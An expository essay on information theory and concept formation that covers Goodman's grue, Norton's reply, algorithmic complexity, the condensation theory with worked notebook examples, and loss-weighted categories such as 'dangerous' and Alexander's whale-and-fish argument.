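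Ruthenis illustrates the stricter definition with a grid of 100 by 100 cells. In every picture, eight adjacent cells are on and the rest are off, and s is the shape that the eight make. The shape is a feature of the whole picture. Because it could appear anywhere and the number of lit cells never varies, it gives almost no information about whether a particular cell is on.

The example doesn't quite satisfy the definition, which requires that the shape carry no information about any group of cells smaller than the whole grid. If one cell is hidden, the other 9,999 always reveal the shape, because the hidden cell must be off if eight of them are on, and on if seven are. Even a quarter of the grid shows the complete shape in roughly a quarter of the pictures. The shape is approximately synergistic over small groups of cells, which may be enough for Ruthenis's purpose but is a weaker property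 than the definition requires.

A second example is a dog made of atoms. No single atom shows that the thing is a dog, so the information isn't redundant across atoms. It isn't synergistic over all of them either, because the head or a strand of DNA is enough. Ruthenis suggests that "dog" is information shared by features such as the skull, the DNA and the bark, each of which depends on many atoms together. (In the vocabulary of Wentworth and Lorell, it is a natural latent over those features.)

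Among ordinary animals, any one feature is enough to identify a dog, so "dog" is redundant across the features. But if statues and laboratory-made chimeras are included, a dog's head is no longer enough. Identifying a dog then takes nearly the whole list of features, and "dog" is closer to synergistic. The coins show how restricting the cases can create redundancy. A and B share no information overall, but among tosses where C is 0 they always match, so knowing either one tells you the other. Considering only ordinary animals is like considering only the tosses where C is 0.

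This definition of synergy removes the target but still depends on the starting variables, so it doesn't make synergy a property of the world alone. If we start from A and B, the synergistic variable is C. If we start from A and C it is B, and if we start from B and C it is A. A list of the four equally likely states, with no columns, gives no reason to prefer any of these. Synergy in the grid also depends on the starting variables. Someone could record each picture by the name of its shape and the position of its top-left corner. Shape would then be a single entry, and finding out whether a particular cell is on would generally take both entries. In the dog example, synergy also depends on what the observer regards as possible.

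Cells and atoms are arguably not arbitrary starting points, because a camera measures light one cell at a time and forces act between particles at particular places. This is a good reason to start from cells rather than from shapes, but it comes from cameras and physics, not from the definition of synergy. Ruthenis's procedure takes the starting variables as given, and the post calls obtaining them "a deceptively major problem".

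Adding the synergistic variable also makes the record of two coins three bits long, when two bits are enough. Ruthenis calls this very inconvenient, and tentatively suggests that the extra bit describes the type of system rather than its current state. Partial information decomposition avoids the problem because it only adds and subtracts amounts of information, without recording the variables themselves. The shortest record of the variables has to leave out one of the three, and deciding which one means choosing coordinates again.

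### Green, blue, grue and bleen

Nelson Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty about ordinary words. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colors swapped.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

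Nothing has to change colour to be grue. The word simply covers green things from one group and blue things from another.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and since t is still in the future, each is also grue. If seeing many green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green", then by the same rule it supports "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds that nobody examines before t are green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

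Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date, since for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions one too. For that person, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Each pair of words defines the other by the same formula. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, regards this argument as the new part of the riddle, because people had known at least since Hume that a pattern can continue in more than one way.

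A concept can be legitimate even if its definition mentions a date or is untidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which is a respectable concept in cosmology. Energy is indispensable in physics, though its full definition is a sum of terms for speed, height, temperature and chemical composition.

In bits, the riddle is the table of coins again. Let colour be 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let time be 0 for things examined before t and 1 for all others. Grue is then 0, and bleen 1, according to

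grue/bleen = colour xor time

colour = grue/bleen xor time

Suppose colour and time are independent and each value is equally likely. Colour alone then gives 0 bits about whether a thing is grue, time alone gives 0 bits, and both together give 1. Grue alone likewise gives 0 bits about colour, and with the time it gives 1. The symmetry is exact, because exchanging the colour column and the grue column produces the same four equally likely rows. No calculation that uses only these probabilities can favour green over grue. (Time is in the same position, since it is colour xor grue. A people who started from colour and grue would have to define "before t" as "green if grue, blue if bleen".)

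### More things to predict

The symmetry holds only while there are no variables besides colour, time and grue. Suppose someone also has to predict the wavelength that a stone reflects, whether it contains the trace of chromium that makes emeralds green, and whether it will match a piece of dyed cloth. Suppose each of these agrees with the stone's colour nine times in ten, whatever the time. Colour then shares about 0.53 bits of information with each of the three, while grue shares none, because half of the grue things are green and half are blue.

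If the three variables follow colour perfectly, the coarsest sufficient partition for them has two groups, green and blue, and takes 1 bit. A record of grue alone is useless for all three, and a record of grue and time is sufficient but takes 2 bits. The green/blue sorting is shorter here because of which variables are being predicted.

The advantage depends on the record omitting the time. Anyone who knows when a stone was examined can convert "grue" into "green" or "blue", and then either word takes 1 bit per stone. In practice, people can usually see a colour without consulting a clock, so the conversion is an extra step that green-speakers avoid.

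"Grue" can also have the advantage. Suppose that a creature's eyes exchange the signals for green and blue at t. If the creature only has to predict the signal it will receive from each stone at the stone's first examination, grue stones will always give it the same signal and green stones will not, so "grue" is the one-bit category for this creature.

This explains why green is more useful than grue for people predicting variables that follow colour, but it doesn't prove that those variables will keep following colour. All the stones examined so far were examined before t, and among them the green ones are exactly the grue ones, so wavelength has correlated equally with both. The calculation with the extra variables assumed an answer to the riddle, which is about what happens after t.

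### Norton's answer

Norton divides the problem into two cases, according to whether anything outside the two pairs of words breaks the symmetry.

In ordinary life, a fact about gems distinguishes green from grue. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but they show no such constancy in "grue-ified" properties that switch at a date. Norton argues that this fact justifies the inference from some emeralds being green to all emeralds being green, and that nothing similar justifies the inference to grue. Quine used the difference to limit such inferences to natural kinds, and a Bayesian can use it to give "all emeralds are grue" a very low prior probability. Norton concedes that each approach has problems, and that one can still ask how anyone knows that gems are constant. Answering that requires further inferences in gemology and chemistry, and eventually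 leads to Hume's problem of induction. Norton claims only that Goodman hasn't added a new problem, except for people who apply the rule "some As are B, so all As are B" to any word.

A defender of grue can respond by redefining the further facts in the same way. They would make wavelength, and every property of chromium, cloth and eyes, switch at t, until they had a complete rival science in which grue is the natural kind. This is Norton's other case, and he thinks it is self-defeating. If two total descriptions have exactly the same form, no fact stated in either can distinguish them, and the best explanation is that they describe one world in two notations. An account of induction therefore shouldn't favor either one.

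Norton illustrates this with a universe that doubles in size overnight. If only lengths doubled, people would notice that sunlight took twice as long to arrive. But if all times also doubled and all masses halved, the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their numerical values, and people could detect the change only through gravity. An emerald that had reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect infrared light at 275 terahertz, but clocks would run at half speed, so every instrument would still read 550. Norton concludes that "green" and "green until the expansion, infrared afterwards" describe the same emeralds in different units.

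The example doesn't work with gravity, because the gravitational constant would become four times as large, so Norton has to assume that there is no gravity. He also admits that he found no simple way to make Goodman's own exchange of green and blue throughout physics. Both difficulties support his view that perfect symmetry requires extraordinary contrivance.

He needs an equally contrived imaginary world to get the symmetry by removing facts. In this one, each emerald is carved as a left hand, a right hand or a sphere, and sits in its own space, unconnected to any other. "Reft-handed" means right-handed if observed before t and left-handed otherwise. In our world a glove would reveal the difference, because a glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits them all. Nobody can carry a glove between disconnected spaces, and there is no fact about whether emeralds in different spaces have the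 same handedness. "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" then both mean only that no emerald is a sphere.

Norton's two cases fit the argument about predicted variables well. When someone grue-ifies everything, the predicted variables change their names along with the categories, but the actual stones are still partitioned the same way, much as renaming the eight numbers didn't change which draws lit the lamp. When someone grue-ifies only the colour words, the wavelengths and dyes stay the same and can count against the new category. Norton's answer doesn't specify which facts a person needs to predict, but for the riddle it is enough that some facts distinguish green from grue.

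### A planet with green and blue suns

A thought experiment from an internet forum describes a planet where "grue" is an everyday word. Several small, mainly green suns are always in the sky, and one large, mainly blue sun rises and sets. Emeralds look green at all hours and sapphires look blue. Diamonds look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up, so the inhabitants call them grue. They can recognise a diamond by its hardness, without knowing the hour or seeing its colour. Nothing on the planet is naturally bleen, and the inhabitants find that idea ridiculous. On a second planet, with one large green sun and many small blue ones, bleen is the familiar word and grue seems odd.

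The rule for the coarsest sufficient partition gives the same result. Emeralds and diamonds can share a label if the only task is to predict how stones look while the blue sun is down. Predicting how they look while it is up as well requires three labels, for stones that are always green, stones that are always blue, and stones that are green while the sun is down and blue while it is up. If the three stones are equally common, the extra label raises the entropy of the record from about 0.92 bits to 1.58.

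On Earth we would call the diamonds white, because they reflect green and blue light equally well. The inhabitants and a visiting physicist would agree about how the diamonds reflect light, but they live under different suns, so they have to predict different appearances.

The story shows that a category can be good even if its definition includes "green at some times, blue at others". It doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because the blue sun rises repeatedly and the inhabitants have seen diamonds in both conditions many times, whereas Goodman's t comes only once and is still in the future.

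### The invariance theorem

Could a universal measure of simplicity decide between green and grue without anyone choosing what to predict? The usual candidate is algorithmic complexity, the shortest-program version of description length. Write K_U(x) for the complexity of x when the programs run on a general-purpose computer U. The invariance theorem is the exact form of the earlier point about translating between programming languages. For any two suitable computers U and V there is a constant c such that

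|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant, roughly the length of the translator, depends on U and V but not on x. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s.

"Suitable" excludes some machines that can compute anything computable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that reads its input as a row of ones, so the number 1,000 requires a thousand symbols instead of about ten bits. Programs for such a machine are far longer than those for a suitable machine, and no constant bounds the difference.

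Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable choices of computer to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But a rule for sorting stones by colour may be shorter than a few hundred bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any string, some machine makes its complexity as low as possible.

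Suppose one programming language has a built-in command for detecting green, and building "grue" from that command and a clock takes 40 extra bits. A second language has a built-in command for grue, and building "green" takes 40 extra bits. The theorem holds for both languages with any constant of 40 or more and gives no reason to prefer either. A common rule halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of length. Under that rule, "all emeralds are green" starts out about a trillion times more probable than "all emeralds are grue" in the first language, and the odds are reversed in the second.

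Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict every one of them correctly. Widening the subject to wavelengths and dyes doesn't help much either, because a programmer using the second language can define "green" once, in 40 bits, and reuse it. One green emerald examined for the first time after t would refute the grue hypothesis in both languages. But someone could then propose another version of grue with a later date, and which hypothesis was simpler would again depend on the language.

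## Organising information by the questions it must answer

Entropy and program length measure how much a record contains, but not how much of it someone has to read to answer a particular question. A record of a stone's colour and the time is as long as a record of grue and the time, but finding the colour requires reading only one entry in the first record and both entries in the second. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory of concepts, called condensation, that ranks records by how much someone has to read to answer questions.

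### Notebooks with tags

In *Condensation*, Demski explains the theory by describing an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a fixed list. The clerks can't memorise all the answers, so they rely on notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The manager wants the clerk to fetch as little text as possible, and doesn't mind how much text stays on the shelves or how hard the clerk has to think.

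Suppose one notebook is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. Both subjects use differential equations, so the manager puts that material in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. If he copied it into the first two instead, the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both. If each visitor asked about only one subject, the clerk would never fetch the material twice, and there would be no reason to have shared notebooks.

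In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers to the questions are the given variables and the contents of the notebooks are latent variables. The tags become the contribution relation, which specifies which given variables each latent variable contributes to. Each given variable's value must follow from the latent variables that contribute to it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, distinguishes latent variables by which observed variables they contribute to, so a notebook's tags are part of its identity.

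If the given variables are the results of many tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the bias is a latent variable that contributes to all of them. Each toss also needs its own latent variable for whatever the bias does not determine. If everyone already knew the bias, it would be a constant and would not need a latent variable. The theory also allows latent variables that are not functions of the given variables, so a new concept doesn't have to be definable in terms of the old ones.

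Demski recommends reading the given variables as "questions of interest to us" rather than as observations. Dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them, and people also ask about things they cannot observe directly. On this reading, the given variables are the variables to be predicted, and the manager chooses what to predict by listing the questions.

Compression, by contrast, aims to make the data as short as possible. The woman who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder could compress the whole diary, but she might then have to decode all of it to find out what came last Tuesday. Arithmetic coding, which gets very close to the theoretical minimum length, has this drawback because it mixes entries together. Demski points out that the shortest program for a set of data could as easily be an incomprehensible mess as a beautiful scientific theory, because the mathematics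 measures only length.

### The simple score and the conditioned score

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. The given variables are the three words.

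The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three ways of storing the words.

| Storage | One word | Two words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one compressed notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in a shared notebook, one further bit for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single compressed notebook is as short as any complete record can be, but it is wasteful for visitors who don't want all three words. Separate notebooks suit visitors who want one word. For visitors who want more, the clerk fetches the topic repeatedly, since "cat" and "dog" each reveal it. Keeping the topic in a shared notebook means the clerk fetches the minimum in every case.

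A useful notebook can still have the wrong tags. Suppose the topic notebook is tagged only for the second and third words. The first word's notebook must then contain the whole word, including the topic. Visitors who ask about the second and third words still get the minimum of 3 bits, but anyone who asks about the first word together with another gets the topic twice.

To write the scores in symbols, let A be the set of questions a visitor asks, and let Y_B be the latent variable whose tags are the set B. The simple score adds up the entropies of all the notebooks that the clerk fetches:

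simple score of A = Σ H(Y_B), over every B that overlaps A

This overstates the cost when one notebook helps to shorten another. Suppose the topic notebook stays as it is, but each word's own notebook now names the full word. A word has an entropy of 2 bits, so the simple score for one question is 1 + 2 = 3. But the clerk never fetches a word's notebook without the topic notebook. Its author can therefore rely on the topic and write a single bit to choose between the two remaining words. The conditioned score takes this into account:

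conditioned score of A = Σ H(Y_B | every Y_C whose tags include all of B's and more), over every B that overlaps A

For the question about one word, this gives 1 + 1 = 2. Under the formula, a notebook can rely only on notebooks that have all of its tags and at least one more, because those are sure to be in the pile with it.

Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the average number of bits needed to record them together. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions, and simply perfect if its simple score does too. Storing the topic and one bit for each word is simply perfect, whereas storing the topic and the full words is perfect but not simply perfect.

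### A desk that answers questions about colour, time and grue

Suppose the list has three questions: what colour a stone is, whether someone examined it before time t, and whether it is grue or bleen. Each has two equally likely answers, and any two answers determine the third. The desk could keep two notebooks, one for colour and one for time. Both notebooks then need a tag for the grue question, because answering it takes both. The desk's other options are to keep notebooks for grue and time, for colour and grue, or for all three.

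| Notebooks | Colour alone | Time alone | Grue alone | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grue and time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Colour and grue | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Colour, time and grue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each storage scheme makes the clerk fetch one bit more than the minimum for exactly one set of questions. If the notebooks record colour and time, this happens when a visitor asks about grue alone. If they record grue and time, it happens when a visitor asks about colour alone. If the clerk keeps all three notebooks, it happens when a visitor asks all three questions, because the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag even though two would be enough.

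The best scheme therefore depends on how often visitors ask each set of questions. Suppose that, of every hundred visitors, 40 ask about colour alone, 25 about time alone, 5 about grue alone, 20 about some pair and 10 about all three. Keeping notebooks for only colour and time wastes 5 bits per hundred visitors, while keeping all three wastes 10, only colour and grue 25, and only grue and time 40. The desk should therefore store colour and time and let clerks work out grue as a compound of the two. If the figures for colour and grue were swapped, it should store grue and time, and colour would be the compound. If visitors hardly ever asked all three questions together, each variable should have its own notebook and none would be compound.

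No scheme gives the minimum for every visitor. Suppose one did. The clerk would fetch 2 bits for all three questions and also 2 bits for colour and time, so the notebook tagged only for grue would be empty. By the same reasoning, the notebooks tagged only for colour or only for time would be empty. Answering only the colour question would take 1 of the 2 bits, leaving 1 bit for the notebook tagged for time and grue but not colour. Each of the other two notebooks with two tags would likewise contain 1 bit. These three notebooks add up to 3 bits, so for the total to be 2, the notebook with all three tags would have to contain −1 bit, which is impossible.

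This impossible number is the interaction information of the three variables. It is the mutual information between two of them minus their mutual information given the third, which here is 0 − 1 = −1. Demski says negative interaction information is the basic reason perfect condensation sometimes doesn't exist. With grue as the target, interaction information equals redundancy minus synergy, so the difficulty comes from synergy.

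Mixing the schemes can't reduce the waste either. Every pair of questions needs at least 2 bits, so the three pairs need at least 6 in total. This total counts a notebook with one tag twice and a notebook with two or three tags three times. The total for the other four visits, one for each single question and one for all three together, counts notebooks with one or two tags the same number of times, but counts those with three tags four times. The second total is therefore also at least 6, while the minimums for those four visits add up to only 5. Every scheme therefore wastes at least one bit across the four, and the manager does best to waste it on the rarest visit.

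### Changing the list of questions

If the desk removes time from the list, a perfect condensation becomes possible. Colour and grue are independent bits, so one notebook for each gives the minimum whether a visitor asks about one or both. Grue is therefore as basic as colour for people with these interests. The desk has no notebook for time, though a clerk who knew both answers could work it out. Notebooks for colour and time would be worse, because a question about grue alone would require both.

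Removing the question about grue instead makes colour and time the perfect pair. Most people are closer to this position, and they also ask about many things that follow colour. Suppose the list has six questions: three about time, grue and colour, and three about wavelength, chromium and dyed cloth, which follow colour perfectly. There are 63 possible sets of questions. Notebooks for colour and time waste a bit on only one set, grue alone, while notebooks for grue and time waste a bit on the 15 sets made up only of colour and the three variables that follow it. Grue and time would be the better choice only if visitors asked about grue alone more often than about those 15 sets combined.

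### When the frequency of questions matters

Demski writes that the probabilities of different questions do not matter if the information can be organised very well. This is true of the three words, because the shared topic notebook gives the minimum for every set of questions, and no other scheme can do better whatever visitors ask. The list of questions still matters, since it determines the minimum for each visit. The probabilities also matter in the grue case, where no perfect condensation exists.

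In a perfect condensation, any single given variable is enough to work out every latent variable that contributes to it. The three words meet this condition, because any one of them reveals the topic. But suppose "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, replaces "cat" and "hammer". A visitor who learns that the first word is "crane" still doesn't know the topic, so there is no longer a perfect condensation.

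| Storage | One word | Two words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Topic in a shared notebook, one further bit for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.875 |

Separate notebooks are now better for visitors who ask about one word, and the shared topic is better for those who ask about three. Whether "topic" is a useful concept at this desk therefore depends on how often visitors ask each kind of question. Changing only two of the words was enough to make those frequencies matter again.

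*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives a visual example. The data are the pixels of an image with two red squares on a black background, and the notebooks are strings that a program uses to draw it. One string describes red squares in general, each square has another string for its own details, and a main string specifies how to combine the others. Reproducing one red pixel takes three of these strings, which is far more information than the pixel needs. Reproducing a whole square takes the same three, which is nearly optimal. The concept of a red square is therefore efficient for answering questions about many of a square's pixels at once.

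Requiring each latent variable to be recoverable from one given variable excludes many useful concepts, including the bias of a coin. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a weaker condition called almost perfect condensation. There must not be too many latent variables, and they must satisfy an approximate independence condition. Each one must also be nearly recoverable from any large enough group of the given variables it contributes to. In the paper's example, the given variables are totals from rolling two biased dice, and each die contributes to many totals. One total gives little information about a die's bias, but many totals together can reveal it.

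If the conditioned score is close to the minimum for every set of questions, the recoverability and independence conditions hold with small errors. For these conditions to imply low scores, recoverability must be stronger, because someone who asks about a single total has to fetch the biases of two dice to learn one number.

Eisenstat wants less artificial examples than the dice, and sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene will generally meet the weaker condition. So it is still unclear how much ordinary data can be organised well enough for the frequencies not to matter. The examples of grue and "crane" suggest that Demski's best case shouldn't be assumed without checking.

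### Answers at a glance

A good condensation lets people answer typical questions by looking at a small part of the record, a property called local relevance. For example, a minus sign at the front shows that a number is negative, and an identity card has its owner's date of birth in one place. The mood of a party and the quality of a painting lack this property, because judging them requires combining cues from around the room or looking at the whole canvas.

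Ordinary compression can destroy local relevance even in very simple data. Suppose someone records each day's weather as 0 for sun, 10 for cloud or 11 for rain. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, no code is shorter on average, and each day has its own digits. If all three are equally common, the entropy is about 1.58 bits a day, but this code uses about 1.67 digits. Getting closer to the minimum requires encoding several days together, so that no digit belongs to a particular day.

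The same difficulty affects the algorithmic version of condensation, in which the notebooks contain strings of digits and the score is their total length. Suppose a coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. A notebook that records one toss still needs a whole digit, however predictable the toss is. A shared notebook giving the bias therefore adds to the total length without shortening the others, even though the bias is the obvious concept to use. The probabilistic version avoids this because entropy can be a fraction of a bit.

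One solution is to make each given variable a bundle of many tosses. Knowing the bias then makes the bundles much shorter, so a notebook for the bias becomes worthwhile. But a visitor who wants to know about one toss has to fetch the whole bundle. Demski warns that bundling makes the score depend heavily on which sets of questions people ask. Bundling also mixes unrelated items again, which condensation was supposed to avoid.

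A better remedy is to let symbols differ in length. In handwriting, a single stroke takes less effort than an elaborate character, so it should stand for something common. To prevent a writer from making every symbol very short, we require the writer to give each symbol a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and set its length in bits to −log₂ of that probability. Shortening one symbol then lengthens others. Three equally common kinds of weather get symbols of about 1.58 bits each, which matches the entropy without combining any days. For the biased coin, heads takes about 0.000014 bits and tails about 16.6, so with enough tosses, giving the bias in the notebook saves more bits than it uses.

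*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* attributes a closely related idea to Eisenstat, in possibly unfinished and unpublished work. The main notebook, which has all the tags, would supply a probability distribution over the contents of the other notebooks, whose scores would depend on those probabilities instead of their lengths. This is tidier in theory but makes examples harder to work out by hand, and it is seldom needed because most useful concepts contain more than one bit. Probability-based scores also don't guarantee local relevance. A writer who cares only about total length can still produce a jumble, so the incentive to keep answers separate must come from a penalty on retrieval.

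### The desk as a model of thinking

Demski doubts that condensation is a very good model of thinking, partly because it ignores how much computation is needed. The clerks can work out anything that follows from the notebooks, and the score doesn't count that work. If they store grue and time, for example, finding the colour adds only the extra bit they fetch to the score, and the conversion itself adds nothing. A person might find the conversion slow, or another calculation impossible, and so have a reason to store the answer even though it follows from what is already stored.

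Demski also finds the rules for fetching artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and both assumptions are hard to justify except by the results they lead to. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one complicated question, and a main notebook could contain instructions for choosing which others to fetch.

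The rule about tags matters in the case of grue. With notebooks for colour, time and grue, a clerk who could choose would fetch only two for a visitor who asked all three questions. Every visit would then use the minimum number of bits, without the one-bit waste, but the shelf would have to hold a third bit that duplicates information in the other two.

Demski points out that complete freedom to choose makes the problem trivial. The manager could compress the answer to every possible request separately, and the clerk would fetch just that answer, so nobody would need shared concepts. But 20 questions give 1,048,575 possible sets of questions to request, and storing an answer for each would take a great deal of storage. Demski therefore suggests counting storage as well as retrieval. Compressing everything together is best if only storage matters, and storing each answer separately is best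 if only retrieval matters. Giving some weight to both might lead to a more realistic theory of why people form general concepts.

The grue desk is a small example of this trade-off. Suppose clerks can choose what to fetch, and 5 in 100 visitors ask about grue alone, fewer than ask about colour alone or time alone. If the record leaves out grue, clerks read an average of 0.05 extra bits per visitor. A separate notebook for grue is worth keeping if this extra reading is a greater burden than storing one more bit. Otherwise, the desk should work out grue from colour and time. The frequencies of the questions still matter under these more realistic rules, unless storage takes so few resources that the desk can keep all three notebooks.

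## When an urgent need favours a gerrymandered category

Some wrong answers do far more harm than others, so the case for keeping an answer ready depends on that harm as well as on how often people ask the question. The scores for the information desk don't include harm, so one bit about a snake's colour counts the same as one bit about whether its bite can kill.

Suppose the animals in a forest belong to two equally common kinds, which differ on ten ordinary yes-or-no features, such as whether they have stripes and whether they sleep by day. Anyone who knows an animal's kind knows all ten. Half the animals are dangerous, and danger is independent of kind. The penalty for a wrong guess is 1 for an ordinary feature and D for danger. A traveller can record only one label per animal, with two possible values.

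If the label gives the kind, the traveller gets all ten ordinary features right but misjudges danger half the time, for an average penalty of D/2. If it gives the danger, the traveller always judges danger correctly but gets each ordinary feature wrong half the time, for an average penalty of 10 × ½ = 5. The danger label is therefore better when D is above 10, the penalty for getting all ten ordinary features wrong. Compromises don't help. For example, using one label for dangerous animals of the first kind and the other for everything else gives an average penalty of 2.5 + D/4, which is halfway between the other two and so never lower than both.

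"Dangerous" is a gerrymandered category when judged by the ordinary features. Half the time, two dangerous animals chosen at random belong to different kinds and differ on all ten features. Learning that an animal is dangerous doesn't help predict any of these features.

### Rare dangers

In practice most dangers are rare, and missing one tends to do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose only 1% of the animals are dangerous, and the loss is 1,000 for treating a dangerous animal as safe and 20 for treating a safe one as dangerous. A traveller who knows only the kind has to treat all the animals alike. Treating them all as safe gives an average loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and fleeing from them all gives 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the traveller treats them as safe. With the danger label, the average loss is still 5. The five other ways to sort the animals into two groups by kind and danger all give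 an average loss of at least 9.95.

| What the notebook records | Average bits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 1 | 10 |
| Danger | 0.08 | 5 |
| "Dangerous", "safe, first kind" or "safe, second kind" | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| Kind and danger | 1.08 | 0 |

The kind label gives about twelve times as much information about the animal as the danger label, but relying on it results in twice the loss. Ranking the labels by mutual information alone would therefore pick the wrong one.

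If the notebook has room for two labels, it should record both kind and danger. Adding danger to a record of kind takes only 0.08 bits and saves 10, while adding kind to a record of danger takes one bit and saves 5. A single label with three values, one for dangerous animals and one for each of the two kinds of safe animal, is almost as good as two labels, because the traveller lacks the kind only for the one animal in a hundred that is dangerous. A mushroom picker's vocabulary might work like this, with a separate name for each edible species and a single word for everything poisonous.

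The result depends on the danger not being too rare. If the penalty for a miss is still 1,000 but fewer than one animal in 200 is dangerous, ignoring the danger adds an average penalty of less than 5 per animal, and the kind label is better again.

Unequal losses also affect where to draw the boundary of "dangerous" when nobody can be sure which animals are dangerous. If an animal is dangerous with probability p, fleeing is better when 1,000p > 20(1 − p), or when p is above 1 in 51. A category of animals to flee from could therefore contain almost fifty harmless animals for every dangerous one and still be right for that decision, though it would seem badly drawn if judged only by how many of its members were dangerous.

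### What urgency changes

Urgency can mean fewer predicted variables, heavier losses or less time to look things up. These affect the best representation in different ways.

A traveller running from an animal no longer cares about its stripes. If danger is the only variable left to predict, the coarsest sufficient partition has two groups, dangerous and safe, and the kind label adds nothing. This holds however much room the notebook has and however little harm a mistake does.

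A larger loss from a miss doesn't change which variables are to be predicted. A traveller who wants to predict everything exactly needs both labels, whether the loss is 10 or a million. The size of the loss affects the choice only when the traveller has to leave something out.

Lack of time affects which label the traveller should read first. Suppose the notebook contains both labels, and the traveller can always read one but has time for the other only half the time. The traveller loses 2.5 on average by reading danger first, and 5 by reading kind first. How the notebook divides the information matters too. It could record the kind and, in place of danger, whether exactly one of "first kind" and "dangerous" is true. The two entries together would contain the same information as before, but a traveller with time for only one of them would lose at least 10 instead of 5. A traveller in a hurry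 needs danger recorded as a separate entry. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* compares condensation to sorting information into droplets, and compression to mashing it all together.

"Things to carry out of a burning house" is a standard example of what psychologists call an ad hoc category, and it involves all three effects. The householder no longer cares about most features of most objects, a few losses would be very large, and there is no time to check an inventory.

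### Whales, fish and King Solomon

The urgency argument that forum writers have made is instead that a label can save a life through its effect on people. It appears in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

In Alexander's story, a time traveller tells King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag*, the Hebrew word usually translated as "fish", but a *behemah*, like a cow or a sheep. Solomon defines *dag* as finned creatures that swim in the sea and *behemah* as creatures that walk on land. The traveller brings up genes, and then the tiny hairs on a whale's skin, but Solomon only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has people who work on ships, while many of the Ministry of Behemah's people hunt on horseback. Alexander concludes that there are facts about whether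 whales have hair or live in the sea, but "no fact of the matter" about whether they are fish.

Solomon's category predicts what it takes to catch an animal, which is what he needs to know, and for that purpose a whale belongs with the herring. The biologist's category is better for predicting how a whale breathes or bears its young. Alexander lists six typical features of fish. Whales live in water, have tails and fins, and are streamlined, but they lack gills, don't lay eggs and fall outside the fishes' part of the evolutionary tree. A simple count is tied at three each, so the result depends on how much weight each feature gets. Biologists use ancestry to break the tie because it matters a great deal to them, while Solomon would use whether the animal lives on land or in water.

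Whale classification has also had consequences outside biology. Najafi and Burnett (2007), in *Cutting the World at Its Joints*, discuss an early nineteenth-century trial over whether a whale was legally a fish. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* goes further than Alexander and argues that whales really were fish while ordinary speakers counted them as fish, and stopped being fish once nearly all educated people said otherwise. On this view, usage decides what the word covers, but that doesn't settle which usage, old or new, is more helpful to someone who has to catch a whale or treat a sick one.

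Alexander compares categories to national borders. Turkey controls a few square metres in the middle of a Syrian village, about twenty miles beyond the main border, because the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks is there. The border looks odd, but it isn't false, and it serves a purpose for Turkey. By the same reasoning, a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids wouldn't be false, but it would be stupid, because it would serve no purpose anyone could have.

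Alexander's urgent case is a transgender man he had just admitted to hospital, who was so distressed that he kept trying to kill himself. Alexander argues that if people can accept an odd border to honour a tomb, they should accept an unexpected member of the category "man" when "it'll save someone's life".

The benefit Alexander has in mind comes from the word's effect on the person it describes, and it would be just as large if the word predicted nothing. The traveller's danger label, by contrast, reduces the harm from wrong predictions. Alexander counts both benefits as goals that a boundary can serve, but Davis's reply depends on distinguishing them.

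### Davis on values and data

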